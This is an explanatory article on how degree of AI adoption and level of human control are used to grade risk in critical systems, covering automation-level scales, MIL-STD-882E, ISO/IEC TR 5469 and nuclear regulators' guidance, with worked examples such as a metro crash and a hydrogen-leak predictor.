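# Degree of AI Adoption and Level of Human Control as Measures of Risk in Critical Systems

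## What degree of AI adoption and level of human control mean

Degree of AI adoption and level of human control are measures that regulators, engineers and researchers use to grade the risk of artificial intelligence (AI) in critical systems. Degree of AI adoption is how far an installation or an industry relies on AI. Level of human control is how much of a decision people make, approve or can reverse in time. A critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, or cut off an essential service such as power, water, transport or payments. Both measures have several meanings, and the usual intuition that risk rises with adoption and falls with control holds better for some of them than for others.

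### Critical systems, risk and exposure

The term "critical system" is broader than "critical infrastructure", a related term in European Union law. A 2022 directive, reproduced in the European Union Agency for Railways' *Critical infrastructure*, applies "critical infrastructure" to any asset, facility, equipment, network or system, or part of one, that is necessary for an essential service. "Critical system" also covers a chemical works that provides no essential service but could poison people nearby.

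*Article 3* of the EU's 2024 AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply. If a valve fails dangerously once in a hundred years and each failure injures ten people, the expected harm is 0.1 injuries a year. A valve that fails once in ten years and injures one person each time has the same expected harm. Multiplying makes hazards easy to rank, but it treats a rare disaster and a series of small accidents as equal, so it is a poor guide to preparing for the disaster.

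Checking such an estimate against realised harm (the deaths, injuries, damage or loss of service that have occurred) also requires knowing the exposure. Exposure is the amount of use, in hours, miles or decisions, over which the accidents happened. Suppose one type of pump controller has had three accidents in a million hours and another has had one in a hundred thousand hours. The first has had more accidents, but the second has the higher rate, at ten per million hours against three.

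The grade of human control also depends on which part of the installation is assessed, so it makes sense only for one function at a time. A power station may use AI to sort maintenance records and, in principle, to trip the turbine. Tripping the turbine is a safety function, meaning one that brings equipment to a safe state or keeps it there. The Act's term "safety component" covers parts that fulfil a safety function and also parts whose failure endangers people or property. A single grade for the whole power station would average the two uses of AI and describe neither accurately.

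### Automation and AI

Most machinery that runs critical systems without people is not AI. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) human factors design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently performing a function that a person used to perform. A float valve that closes when a tank is full fits that definition.

The EU's definition distinguishes AI systems by their ability to infer from inputs how to generate outputs. *Recital 12*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, excludes systems that only execute rules "defined solely by natural persons". For example, the controller of a valve that doses chlorine into drinking water is automation if it follows an engineer's written rule, such as "open further when chlorine falls below this value", but AI if it uses a model that has learned from ten years of readings how much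 chlorine the water will need by evening. The difference matters for safety because an engineer can read the written rule and list the conditions in which it will go wrong, but has to find those conditions for the learned model by testing, and may miss some.

The border between AI and other software is less clear than the example suggests. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) count expert systems as AI, although human experts supply the knowledge in them. The guidelines exclude systems that speed up or approximate well-established optimisation methods, such as linear and logistic regression. Two water companies with similar forecasting tools could honestly give different answers to the question "Do you use AI?", and any count of AI adoption has the same problem.

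The word "autonomy" causes even more confusion. On the Commission's reading, a system has some autonomy if it can generate an output that nobody exactly specified, even when a person types in the inputs and the output is only a recommendation. *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), a standard from the international bodies ISO and IEC, defines the term much more narrowly. It calls a system autonomous only if it can change its own goal or its intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. A system that works without human intervention under specified conditions is "automated", and one that operates under outside control or oversight is "heteronomous". Under these definitions, a driverless train is not autonomous. Someone who says a plant runs "autonomous AI" therefore needs to specify which sense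 applies.

### Ten levels and four stages

The scales of human control are older than the present kind of AI. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control undersea vehicles, and the arms and sensors on them, from a distance. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and no robot could do one-of-a-kind repair jobs unaided. The practical question was how to divide the work between an operator at the surface and a computer. Their answer was a scale of ten levels, which researchers now mostly cite in the wording that Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens gave it in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). In paraphrase:

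| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Offers the full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
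| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer so decides |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

The largest step is probably from level 5 to level 6. If the operator is distracted, a level 5 system does not act, but a level 6 system goes ahead. Which is safer depends on the function. For an emergency shutdown, level 6 is safer because the danger is in failing to act.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens saw that the scale mainly describes how someone chooses an action and carries it out, and that a good deal happens before that. They split a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. Here is how an AI system for the chlorine valve might look, with rough levels for each stage:

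| Stage | What happens at the valve | Approximate level |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The AI discards sensor readings that it classes as faulty, and lists them only on request | 8 |
| Analysing it | The AI forecasts chlorine levels across the network and shows the operator the result | 7 |
| Choosing an action | The AI suggests one valve setting | 4 |
| Carrying it out | The operator turns the valve by hand | 1 |

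Human control is weaker than the last two rows alone suggest. Nothing moves until a person moves it, but the operator judges the suggestion from information that the AI has already filtered. If the AI has discarded the readings from the only working sensor, the forecast and the suggested setting will agree, and both will be wrong. In the opposite arrangement, which is also common, an operator chooses the setting (level 1) and a motor carries it out without further confirmation (level 10). Few engineers would worry about this arrangement.

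*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) describes the same kind of mixture in data analysis software. Many of the systems it covers operated at level 4, automating the whole analysis and leaving users only to agree or disagree with a recommendation. This goes against the standing advice to decide which parts of a task need automating and then set a level for each. The survey also found that studies at the same level contradicted one another on whether experts showed automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output too readily, so the level alone did not determine how well people checked the machine.

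A more basic objection to the scale is that it has only one dimension. Each step up gives the computer more control and the person less, as if the two were dividing a fixed quantity. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) reports that the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman criticized this view in 2022 as oversimplified, outdated and potentially dangerous, and proposed separate axes for automation and human control. At the water plant, for example, an AI might open and close the inlet of a reservoir that takes six hours to fill, while the operators have a live level gauge, an alarm and a manual valve. Automation is high, and so is human control, because people have hours to notice and undo a mistake. If the reservoir were instead a small pressure vessel that could burst in four seconds, the operators would lose that control even with the same equipment, because they would not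 have time to react.

One-dimensional scales are nevertheless still in use. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) is a scheme for grading AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in several steps. It uses a five-level scale by Feng and colleagues, which it traces back through the automation levels for cars to Sheridan and Verplank. The scale names each level after the user's role, from operator (who directs every action) through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. ARC calls for stricter governance at higher levels.

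### In, on and out of the loop

Many policy documents use just three terms, which describe a person's place in the "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With humans out of the loop, nobody watches, or nobody can intervene before the action takes effect. These terms match the ten levels only loosely. Levels 1 to 5 put the person in the loop, level 6 puts the person on it and level 10 leaves the person out. Levels 7 to 9 could be either "on" or "out", depending on whether somebody is watching and can still undo the action by the time they find out about it.

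The stated level of human control tends to differ from the actual level on that last condition. To intervene, a person has to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and have the means to do it, all before the harm occurs. If the person lacks the time, information, skill or attention to do this, their control is nominal because they cannot use it in practice.

A crash in Taiwan is an example of nominal control. On May 10, 2023, part of a crane fell onto the track of the Taichung metro, which runs driverless trains with a staff member on board. According to the investigators' timeline in Taipei Times (2023), the crane boom landed at 12:27:03 and a train left the nearby station at 12:27:29. Two seconds later, a security guard waved to warn the staff member on the train, which hit the boom 15 seconds after the warning, at 12:27:46. One person died and 15 were injured. The metro's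 chief of operations said that stopping a train takes about 20 seconds, whether from the control centre or through the computer that works the onboard emergency brake.

On an organisation chart, this train had several humans on the loop, but none of them could have stopped it in the time left after the warning. Yet 43 seconds passed between the fall of the boom and the crash, more than twice the time a remote stop needed. Station security had seen the boom on the track, but FTV News' *Transport board releases report on deadly Taichung MRT accident* (2024) reports that the platform had no equipment for stopping the train and that the investigators thought emergency stop buttons there might have averted the accident. Installing them would not have required any change to the level of automation.

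Driverless metros of this type run on signalling rules that engineers wrote, so the example concerns automation, not AI. The train also did not create the hazard. According to Taipei Times (2024), the investigators' final report listed the main causes as the improper operation of a tower crane and the lack of clear limits on construction beside the line. Weak human control allowed someone else's error to result in a fatal collision.

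### Three senses of adoption

People use "degree of AI adoption" to mean at least three quantities. Breadth is the share of organisations or installations that use AI at all. Depth is how much the outcome of a function depends on AI output. Concentration is how many installations depend on the same model or supplier, and so can fail together.

If 80 of a country's 100 water companies use a chatbot to draft letters to customers, breadth is 80 percent, while depth in water treatment is zero. Suppose one of those 80 then connects an AI model to its chlorine valve and lets the model set the dose. Depth at that company rises sharply, but breadth does not change because a survey had already counted the company as a user. A year later, ten companies have such models, each from a different supplier. One supplier then buys the other nine and moves all ten plants onto one model. Breadth and depth stay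 the same, but concentration rises from one plant per model to ten.

Breadth is the easiest of the three to measure, since a questionnaire is enough, but it has the weakest connection with danger. Depth is harder to measure. One could record how often operators follow the AI's suggestion, but a rate of 98 percent could mean either that they rely on the AI or that they are competent and would have chosen the same setting anyway. Telling these apart requires finding out what the operators would have done without the suggestion, for instance by withholding it on some days. To measure concentration, one has to know which model each product uses, and the company that bought the product may not know.

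### An illustrative calculation

A simple formula shows how adoption and control might combine. It is an illustration with invented numbers and not an established model of risk:

**harmful events per year = N × r × e × (1 − c)**

N is the number of installations that use AI for some function, r is the number of AI-influenced decisions each makes per year, e is the rate of dangerous errors per decision, and c is the chance that a person catches an error in time. N measures breadth, though only among installations that use AI for this function, and r measures part of depth. Their product, N × r, is the exposure. The level of human control enters through c, which reflects what people actually catch rather than what procedures expect them to catch, so c is zero when control is purely nominal. The formula counts every uncaught error as one harmful event. Calculating risk would also require multiplying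 by severity.

If 100 installations (N = 100) each make 10,000 decisions a year, with one dangerous error per 100,000 decisions, they make ten dangerous errors a year. If people catch 90 percent of those errors (c = 0.9), one gets through and causes a harmful event. If N doubles to 200 and c falls to 0.7, the installations make 20 dangerous errors a year and people miss six, so there are six harmful events. Doubling N doubles the number of harmful events, and the fall in c triples it because the share of errors people miss rises from 10 to 30 percent.

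Rising AI adoption and falling human control are likely to arrive together. If a plant's AI makes 10,000 decisions a year, an operator has about 27 a day to review and can check each with some care. At 100,000, a decision arrives about every five minutes around the clock, and the operator starts approving them out of habit. Companies also adopt AI partly to run more sites with fewer staff, so each person has more to watch. Operators lose practice as well. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reported that people recovered less well from an automation failure when they had stopped carrying out the task themselves. Adopting more AI may therefore reduce human control without anyone deciding that it should, even though a chart with adoption on one axis and control on the other makes it look as if a manager can set them separately.

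The result should also be compared with the risk without AI, because people caused accidents in these systems long before AI arrived. Suppose that operators working without AI would make two dangerous errors per 100,000 decisions, and that their colleagues would catch nine in ten. The original 100 installations would then have two harmful events a year without AI and one with it, so adoption prevents one. If c falls to 0.7 while N stays at 100, there are three events a year with AI, so adoption adds one. The break-even point is c = 0.8. Designers who measured safety by e alone would miss that an AI making half as many errors as people can still cause more harm if the checking gets bad enough.

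The formula does not include concentration, and no adjustment to N or r can add it, because concentration leaves the average unchanged. If each of the 100 installations has a 1 percent chance of a harmful event in a given year, the expected total is one event a year. If the installations fail independently, about 37 percent of years pass without an event, and the chance of ten or more in the same year is below one in ten million. If all 100 instead run the same model, and a single flaw causes them all to fail at once, the expected total is still one a year. But on average 99 years in 100 pass without an event, and in the remaining year all 100 installations fail together, when no neighbouring plant can lend staff or supply water. The accident record gives little warning of this, because under the shared model the probability of a decade without an event is about 90 percent.

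## Two engineering standards: MIL-STD-882E and ISO/IEC TR 5469

The illustrative formula N × r × e × (1 − c) requires a value for e, the rate of dangerous errors per decision, which engineers can rarely supply for software. MIL-STD-882E, the US military's general standard for system safety, and ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI in safety equipment, both deal with this by grading the software's role instead of its chance of failure. MIL-STD-882E covers all software, while TR 5469 covers only AI.

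### Why the failure rate of software is hard to estimate

Engineers can often estimate hardware failure rates from past failures. If five of a navy's 1,000 identical pumps seize in a year, about five will probably seize the next year. The US Department of Defense's MIL-STD-882E, *System Safety* (2012), therefore grades an ordinary hazard by the severity and probability of the accident it could cause. It uses four severity categories, from negligible to catastrophic, and six probability levels, from eliminated to frequent.

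Software fails every time it receives an input that its programmers handled wrongly, rather than by wearing out. Its failure rate is therefore the rate at which such inputs occur, which depends on where people use it. Ten years without a failure at a river pumping station is weak evidence that the same controller will be reliable on the coast, where salt makes the sensors drift. The Department of Defense concludes that the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot be derived from historical data.

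Testing can put an upper limit on the failure rate, but usually a loose one. If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of running T hours without failure is exp(−λT). Setting that probability to 5 percent gives T ≈ 3/λ. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one failure per 10,000 hours, testers need about 30,000 hours without a failure, which 100 test vehicles could cover in under two weeks. For one failure per 100 million hours, the same vehicles would need more than 300 years. The result also holds only for the version they tested, in conditions like those of the test.

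Trained models are even harder to verify. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an edition of TR 5469 with identical text, the parameters of a neural network are often too complex for people to understand, analyse or verify. Training can also overemphasise common situations at the expense of the rare, extreme ones in which a safety function has to work.

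One cautious response is to assume that the software will fail. Slides from NDIA, the US defence industry's association, quote a military handbook's rule for fault trees, which are diagrams used to calculate the probability of an accident from the failure probabilities of parts. Engineers must set the failure probability of software to 1 unless they have analysis to support a lower figure. Without such analysis, if the only backup is a relief valve that sticks once in 1,000 demands, the tree gives one accident per 1,000 demands, however reliable the software actually is.

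Some newer projects are trying to bring failure rates back. According to *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026), a report in Chinese state media, experts from China and the US are jointly leading work on an international standard for AI in cars. Li Bo, a researcher at China's automotive standards institute, said that automated driving should have at most one failure per 10,000 operating hours, and that developers would have to divide this allowance among the AI subsystems. ISO/IEC's *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Reliability assessment of AI systems*, a proposal that went to ballot in November 2024, would set out statistical methods for measuring reliability. Testers could check Li's target, but it would be much too loose for many safety functions, because at that rate a continuously running protection system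 would fail about every 14 months.

### The five software control categories

In place of probability, MIL-STD-882E uses the degree of control that software has over hazardous equipment. The 2012 text defines five categories, here in paraphrase:

| Category | Name | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment, with no possibility of anyone or anything stepping in to prevent an accident |
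| 2 | Semi-autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to step in, or displays information on which an operator must act immediately |
| 3 | Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a separate "control entity" has to complete, or supplies information for critical decisions, with several independent safeguards in either case |
| 4 | Influential | Gives operators safety-related information, but nobody has to act on it to avoid an accident |
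| 5 | No safety impact | Neither controls hazardous equipment nor supplies safety-related information |

The numbering runs opposite to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels, since category 1 is the most automated. "Autonomous" has yet another meaning here. A few lines of fixed code that close a valve in 50 milliseconds could be in category 1, because nobody would have time to stop them.

Each category combines with the severity of the possible accident to give a "software criticality index" from 1 to 5. An accident is catastrophic if it could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage or a loss of at least $10 million.

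| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index determines how thoroughly developers must check the software. At index 1, they must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and do in-depth safety testing. Index 2 drops the analysis of the code, and index 3 drops the analysis of the design as well. Index 4 requires only safety testing, and index 5 requires nothing. If a team leaves out the work for index 1, it must record the software's contribution to risk as high. The programme manager then decides whether to pay for the work or prepare a case for accepting a high risk.

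*Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems* (Tran, Tran and Tran, 2022) calls this use of control categories a unique feature of the standard. The matrix allocates checking effort. Although it looks like a risk chart, the Department of Defense states that it "is not an assessment of risk". Its grades are therefore difficult to compare with accident records. If category 1 software had fewer accidents per hour than category 4 software, that would not show that autonomy is safe, because the extra checking that comes with category 1 could account for the difference.

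### A catastrophic hazard with and without an operator

Suppose a ship's engine room has a system that floods it with carbon dioxide to put out fires. Releasing the gas while crew are inside could kill them, so the hazard is catastrophic. If the software opens the gas valves the moment it detects a fire, it is in category 1 and its index is 1. The developers have to analyse everything down to the code.

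Now suppose that the valves stay shut until an operator presses a button to confirm, which puts a human in the loop, in the terms of the previous section. The room also gets a second, independent set of fire detectors and a lock that blocks the gas while anyone is inside. Together, these changes move the software to category 3 and its index to 2, so the developers no longer have to analyse the code. If the gas were instead released after a countdown that the operator or the lock could interrupt, the human would be on the loop. The software would then be in category 2, where the index for a catastrophic hazard is still 1.

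The reduction is reasonable if the operator and the safeguards catch more errors than the omitted analysis would have removed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that leaving out the code analysis doubles the rate of dangerous errors, and that the other safeguards catch none of them. If the operator catches 90 percent of the errors, the design with the operator has a fifth as many accidents as the automatic one. If the operator catches only 30 percent, it has 1.4 times as many. The break-even point is 50 percent.

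An operator with only nominal control would catch almost none of the software's false alarms. If the operator's only screen shows the output of the same fire-detection software, the operator will see a fire and press the button whenever the software falsely reports one. The software has then in effect released the gas by itself, and it was checked less than it would have been with no operator.

A careful assessor would not put that design in category 3, because the definition requires redundant sources of safety information as well as independent safeguards. But those are features of the equipment, and the category tables do not require anyone to measure how often operators reject a wrong command. An operator with two good screens can still approve everything out of habit. The Department of Defense relies less on people in its list of ways to reduce risk. It ranks training and procedures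 last, together with signs and protective equipment, and advises against relying on them alone for critical or catastrophic hazards.

The 2012 text appears to state one of the conditions for real control backwards. Category 2 includes software that displays a warning on which an operator must act, and the definition assumes that the time available "does not exceed" the time needed for an adequate response. Read literally, this means that operators never have more time than they need and may have too little. The drafters presumably meant that operators have at least enough time to respond.

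The current edition is the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), which includes a first set of changes. NDIA slides from 2024 reported 62 gaps in the standard and described plans for a successor, MIL-STD-882F, subject to approval. The Department of the Air Force's safety instruction *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (May 2026) still cites 882E.

### Usage levels and technology classes

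For a neural network, the work that 882E requires at index 1 could miss most of what matters. A team could analyse every line of the code that runs the network and learn little about how it will respond to an unusual input, because training has put that behaviour into the parameters. TR 5469 therefore adds a second axis to the role of the AI, namely how far engineers have methods for verifying it. (The nuclear regulators' chart in the next section also has two axes, but different ones.)

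The first axis has six usage levels. The examples below are for a hypothetical chemical reactor with an emergency shutdown that cuts off the feed when the pressure gets too high.

| Usage level | Where the AI is | Example at the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, where it can make decisions automatically | A neural network decides when to shut the reactor down |
| A2 | In the safety system, but unable to make decisions automatically | A neural network looks for faults in the pressure sensors |
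| B1 | Only in the development of the safety system, for a function that can make decisions automatically | Engineers use AI to write the shutdown program |
| B2 | Only in the development of the safety system, for a function that cannot | Engineers use AI to write the program that looks for sensor faults |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | AI runs the reactor's normal controls, so it affects how often the shutdown has to act |
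| D | Outside the safety function, and separate enough to have no effect on it | AI forecasts the site's electricity bill on an isolated computer |

The second axis has three technology classes. AI belongs to class I if engineers can develop and review it under existing functional safety standards, such as the IEC 61508 series. An example is a simple linear formula whose parameters an engineer has chosen by hand. AI belongs to class II if those standards are not enough but engineers can identify additional methods to compensate, and to class III if they cannot identify such methods. One product can contain more than one class. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition gives the example of a neural network whose underlying C++ libraries are in class I, while the deep learning model is more likely to be in class II or III. The class also depends on the state of knowledge, so an unchanged model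 could move from class III to class II if somebody found a way to verify it.

At levels A1 to C, the outcome depends on the class. Developers of class I technology can apply the methods of existing standards. For class II, they also have to work out additional requirements for each level. For class III, no adequate set of methods was known when ISO and IEC published the report in 2024. At level D, AI of any class is acceptable, even if it keeps learning while in use, because the safety function does not depend on the AI. At the other levels, the AI has to finish learning during development.

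TR 5469 gives people a smaller role than MIL-STD-882E does. At the reactor, a team with a class III model could restrict it to advising an operator instead of letting it shut the plant down. A similar change might reduce the checking required under 882E, but under TR 5469 it moves the model from A1 to A2, where there are still no adequate methods for class III. Only separating the AI from the safety function avoids this problem, so a team that cannot verify its model has a strong incentive to argue that it belongs at level D.

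The table is less convincing for AI coding tools. If a large language model counts as class III, the table implies that there are no adequate methods for using it to write the shutdown program (level B1), even if the result is 200 lines of ordinary code that an engineer can review like a colleague's. However, the classification is only an example in a technical report, and nobody has to follow it exactly.

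### Human supervisors in clause 8.2

TR 5469 discusses human control separately, in clause 8.2, which defines the level of automation as the extent to which an AI system functions independently of human supervision and control. This level determines what operators can know and do about the system. Highly automated systems can behave in unexpected ways that are hard to detect and control.

The clause describes a "supervisor" that validates or approves the AI's decisions. The supervisor could be a technical device, such as a second, conventional safety system, but this is not always feasible when the decisions are very complex or the system has learned new behaviour. It could also be a person, perhaps with a simulator that shows the results of different decisions. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, a human in the loop sometimes fails to reduce the risk enough, and can add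 to it. Its example is a driver who takes over from an automated car because they do not know that there is black ice on the road and cannot understand why the car is going so slowly.

The formula in the previous section does not account for the driver in the black ice example, who introduced an error when the system was right. In the formula, the worst a person can do is catch nothing (c = 0). A fuller model would need another term for harmful interventions, and someone would have to measure it.

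ISO and IEC are now writing a successor to TR 5469, called TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. It will have three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples. Part 1 matters most because TR 5469 contains no requirements. According to DIN's German project record, *Artificial intelligence*, engineers should use Part 1 together with existing functional safety standards, so it will not replace them. A joint group of AI and functional safety specialists is drafting the series, according to the British standards body BSI. Part 1 entered the work programme in May 2024, and the comment period on a committee draft of Part 3 closed on April 11, 2026. In October 2026, the designers of the hydrogen-leak predictor below still described TS 22440 as a committee draft.

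### A hydrogen-leak predictor

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) uses TR 5469 to classify an AI system for ships that refuel with compressed hydrogen. Hydrogen is flammable at concentrations between 4 and 75 percent in air. If a leak in the space around a ship's tank connection brings the concentration up to 4 percent, an emergency shutdown automatically closes the valves and stops the pumps. The shutdown is costly and disruptive, so the AI is meant to warn operators early enough for them to prevent it by slowing the refuelling or turning on ventilation.

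Seven small neural networks first estimate the size of the leak from the first ten seconds of sensor readings, and the system averages their estimates. A statistical model called a Gaussian process then forecasts how the hydrogen will spread, with a range of uncertainty at each point. Flehmig and colleagues trained and tested both steps on 22 physical experiments and ten computer simulations of leaks in a channel 5.8 metres long, because they knew of no open data from a real ship.

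They rate the system as level D. The shutdown has its own conventional logic, responds to its sensors whatever the AI predicts, and meets the required level of safety without the AI. The AI receives copies of the sensor readings and can only give advice. On this view, a bad forecast might lead to an unnecessary precaution but could not stop the valves from closing.

There is a good case for level C instead. Level D requires the AI to have no impact on the safety function, and TR 5469's example of level C is AI that changes the demand rate, which is how often a safety system has to act. The predictor's purpose is to reduce that rate. Level C also includes AI that clearly provides additional risk reduction and whose failure is not critical, which is close to how the predictor's designers describe it.

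The demand rate matters because no shutdown system works every time. In an invented example, a refuelling station has ten serious leaks a year, and its shutdown system fails once in 1,000 demands. Without the AI, operators deal with five of the leaks before the gas reaches the limit. The shutdown system has to stop the other five, and fails about once in 200 years. With good AI forecasts, operators deal with nine leaks, and the shutdown system fails about once in 1,000 years. With falsely reassuring forecasts, they deal with only two, and it fails about once in 125 years. The AI changes the risk by changing how many leaks the operators deal with, even though the shutdown system is the same in all three cases.

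Operators can also trigger the shutdown by hand, for example if the automatic logic fails or gas collects where there is no sensor. They are less likely to do so if the forecast looks reassuring. The forecast uses the sensors' readings, so it is not an independent check on them. If a sensor reads too low, the automatic shutdown may be late, and the operator may see a forecast that suggests there is no hurry.

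The test results make a misleading forecast plausible. When the second model relied on the first one's estimate of the leak, its predicted concentrations were off by an average of 2.5 percentage points, compared with a flammability limit of 4 percent. The tests included concentrations of up to about 30 percent, so errors near the limit may be smaller. The estimates of leak size were also less accurate for a few of the larger leaks. Flehmig and colleagues report a slight tendency to underestimate leaks, which would be more dangerous than overestimating them. But their figures imply a slight overestimate, because they define the error as the true value minus the predicted one and give its average as −0.023 grams per second.

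The system shows operators how uncertain it is by giving ranges of concentrations, which were if anything too wide. With the true leak size as input, ranges meant to contain 95 percent of the measurements contained 99 percent. They were about 13 percentage points wide on average, more than three times the flammability limit, so an operator near the limit could easily see a range that includes both safe and flammable concentrations. The designers recommend that operators who are unsure trigger a safety barrier instead of waiting. If operators do so consistently, the forecasts are unlikely to make them too relaxed, but the forecasts will also prevent fewer interruptions.

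At level C, the model could not go on learning in service, and its designers would need to show that it belongs to class II, using additional methods to make up for what existing standards do not cover. Their design may already meet part of this requirement, since it checks incoming sensor data and includes a monitor that flags unfamiliar situations. But they acknowledge that data-driven models cannot yet achieve the low failure rates that safety-related systems need, and they call the design an initial baseline. A simulator study could help settle the rating. Operators would handle the same leaks with accurate forecasts, with wrong forecasts and with none, while researchers counted how often the shutdown had to act. If wrong forecasts changed that number, the AI would not belong in level D.

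## Nuclear power: the regulators' chart and the control-room experiments

A nuclear reactor's protection system can already shut the reactor down without an operator's approval. It follows fixed rules, stopping the reactor if the pressure or temperature passes a set limit, and the operators find out as it happens. Nuclear regulators are therefore used to machines that act alone, but AI is harder for them because engineers cannot list in advance everything it might do.

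*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) is a joint paper by the nuclear regulators of Canada (CNSC), the UK (ONR) and the US (NRC). It sorts AI systems on a chart by how much a failure of the AI would matter and how much autonomy the AI has. The autonomy axis is a version of the level of human control. The paper is neither a requirement nor official guidance, and one regulator may refuse a use of AI that another accepts.

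The chart is based on the assumption that people can catch an AI's mistakes when it has little autonomy, but are less able to as its autonomy increases. Psychologists have tested a similar assumption about ordinary automation for decades, partly in simulated nuclear control rooms, and they disagree about the results.

### Four regions on two axes

The two axes divide the chart into four regions. The examples in the upper row come from the regulators, and those in the lower row are invented.

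| | Less autonomy: people decide with the AI's help | More autonomy: the AI decides, supervised or not |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure could significantly affect safety or security** | Region 3: AI helps engineers design or maintain a safety system | Region 4: AI optimises the control or protection of the reactor |
| **Failure has little or no effect on either** | Region 1: AI suggests a schedule for training courses | Region 2: AI runs the heating in the visitor centre |

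Regions 3 and 4 differ in whether people can check the AI's output before it takes effect. In region 4 a check may be technically possible, but not within a reasonable time. Whether there is enough time depends on the plant as much as on the AI. Suppose a model proposes new settings for the pumps that feed water to the steam generators. If engineers apply the settings at the next refuelling outage, they have months to check them, and the model is in region 3. If the same model, with its code unchanged, applies them within seconds, it is in region 4.

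Region 3 is still risky, even though people have time to check the AI's output. An AI that helps to plan inspections could leave out a cracked weld, and if the reviewer misses this, the crack could grow for years before anyone finds it. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC therefore call for a robust process to verify any output in region 3. They also warn of common-cause failure if several reactors use the same AI system, which is the problem of concentration. The chart has no axis for concentration, so a model used at one reactor would occupy the same point as the same model used at 50.

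In region 4, either the AI has to work properly or something more robust has to limit the damage when it does not. Showing that the AI works properly is hard, because the regulators know of no method for quantifying the failure probability of an AI component. They suggest using conventional equipment to limit what the AI can do. For example, an AI might choose how fast to change the reactor's power while a simple limiter blocks any change above a fixed rate. If every output that the limiter lets through is safe, engineers do not need to know how often the AI is wrong. Where no conventional system could prevent the consequences, the regulators expect AI to be very hard to justify.

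The regulators state that the chart does not show how to quantify the risk. Its regions are not steps on a single scale, and the paper does not establish whether region 2 or region 3 is riskier. A system's position on the chart, like the software criticality index in MIL-STD-882E, is mainly a guide to how closely people should examine the system.

### Maintenance advice and reactor trips

The regulators' best example shows how easily someone could put a system in the wrong row. An AI analyses maintenance data from a power station's turbine and advises which jobs the staff can do less often. Less maintenance could make the turbine trip (shut down automatically) more often when nothing is wrong. A turbine trip can lead to a reactor trip, which places a demand on the reactor's safety systems. The AI can therefore affect safety by changing how often those systems have to work, like the hydrogen-leak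 predictor in the previous section. Someone who missed this effect might choose region 1, because the turbine is not a safety system and the AI only gives advice.

Human control is unlikely to catch this. A maintenance engineer can check each recommendation and find it reasonable, because the harm comes from many small reductions together. A single plant's record would not help much either. As a hypothetical example, suppose a reactor normally trips once every two years and the AI's advice raises that rate by half. Over four years, the plant would expect three trips instead of two. But a plant with no increase would have three or more trips in that time about a third of the time, so the managers could not tell whether the advice was to blame.

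Across 50 reactors, the same increase would raise the expected number of trips in four years from 100 to 150, which would be easy to notice. By then, however, all 50 would have followed the advice for years. A trial at half of the reactors would give a clearer answer and expose fewer plants.

A system can also move up the chart without any change to the AI. The regulators describe a fire-detection model that a plant first uses in an auxiliary building and then wants to use in a room with safety equipment. A missed fire would be more serious there, and the model could miss fires more often because it was not trained on pictures of that room. An assessor who kept the model's original grade would overlook both changes.

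### The autonomy levels behind the horizontal axis

The horizontal axis comes from NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, which covers the fiscal years 2023 to 2027. The plan has five "notional" levels, here in paraphrase:

| Level | Name | How the plant uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI not used | Not at all |
| 1 | Insight | AI assists human decisions, in ways that would not affect safety, security or control of the plant |
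| 2 | Collaboration | AI makes recommendations that could affect them, and a person vets the recommendations and carries them out |
| 3 | Operation | AI makes decisions and runs operations that could affect them, under human oversight |
| 4 | Fully autonomous | AI does so without relying on human intervention or oversight |

The chart puts levels 1 and 2 in its left half and levels 3 and 4 in its right half. The dividing line is close to the step from level 5 to level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the machine stops waiting for approval.

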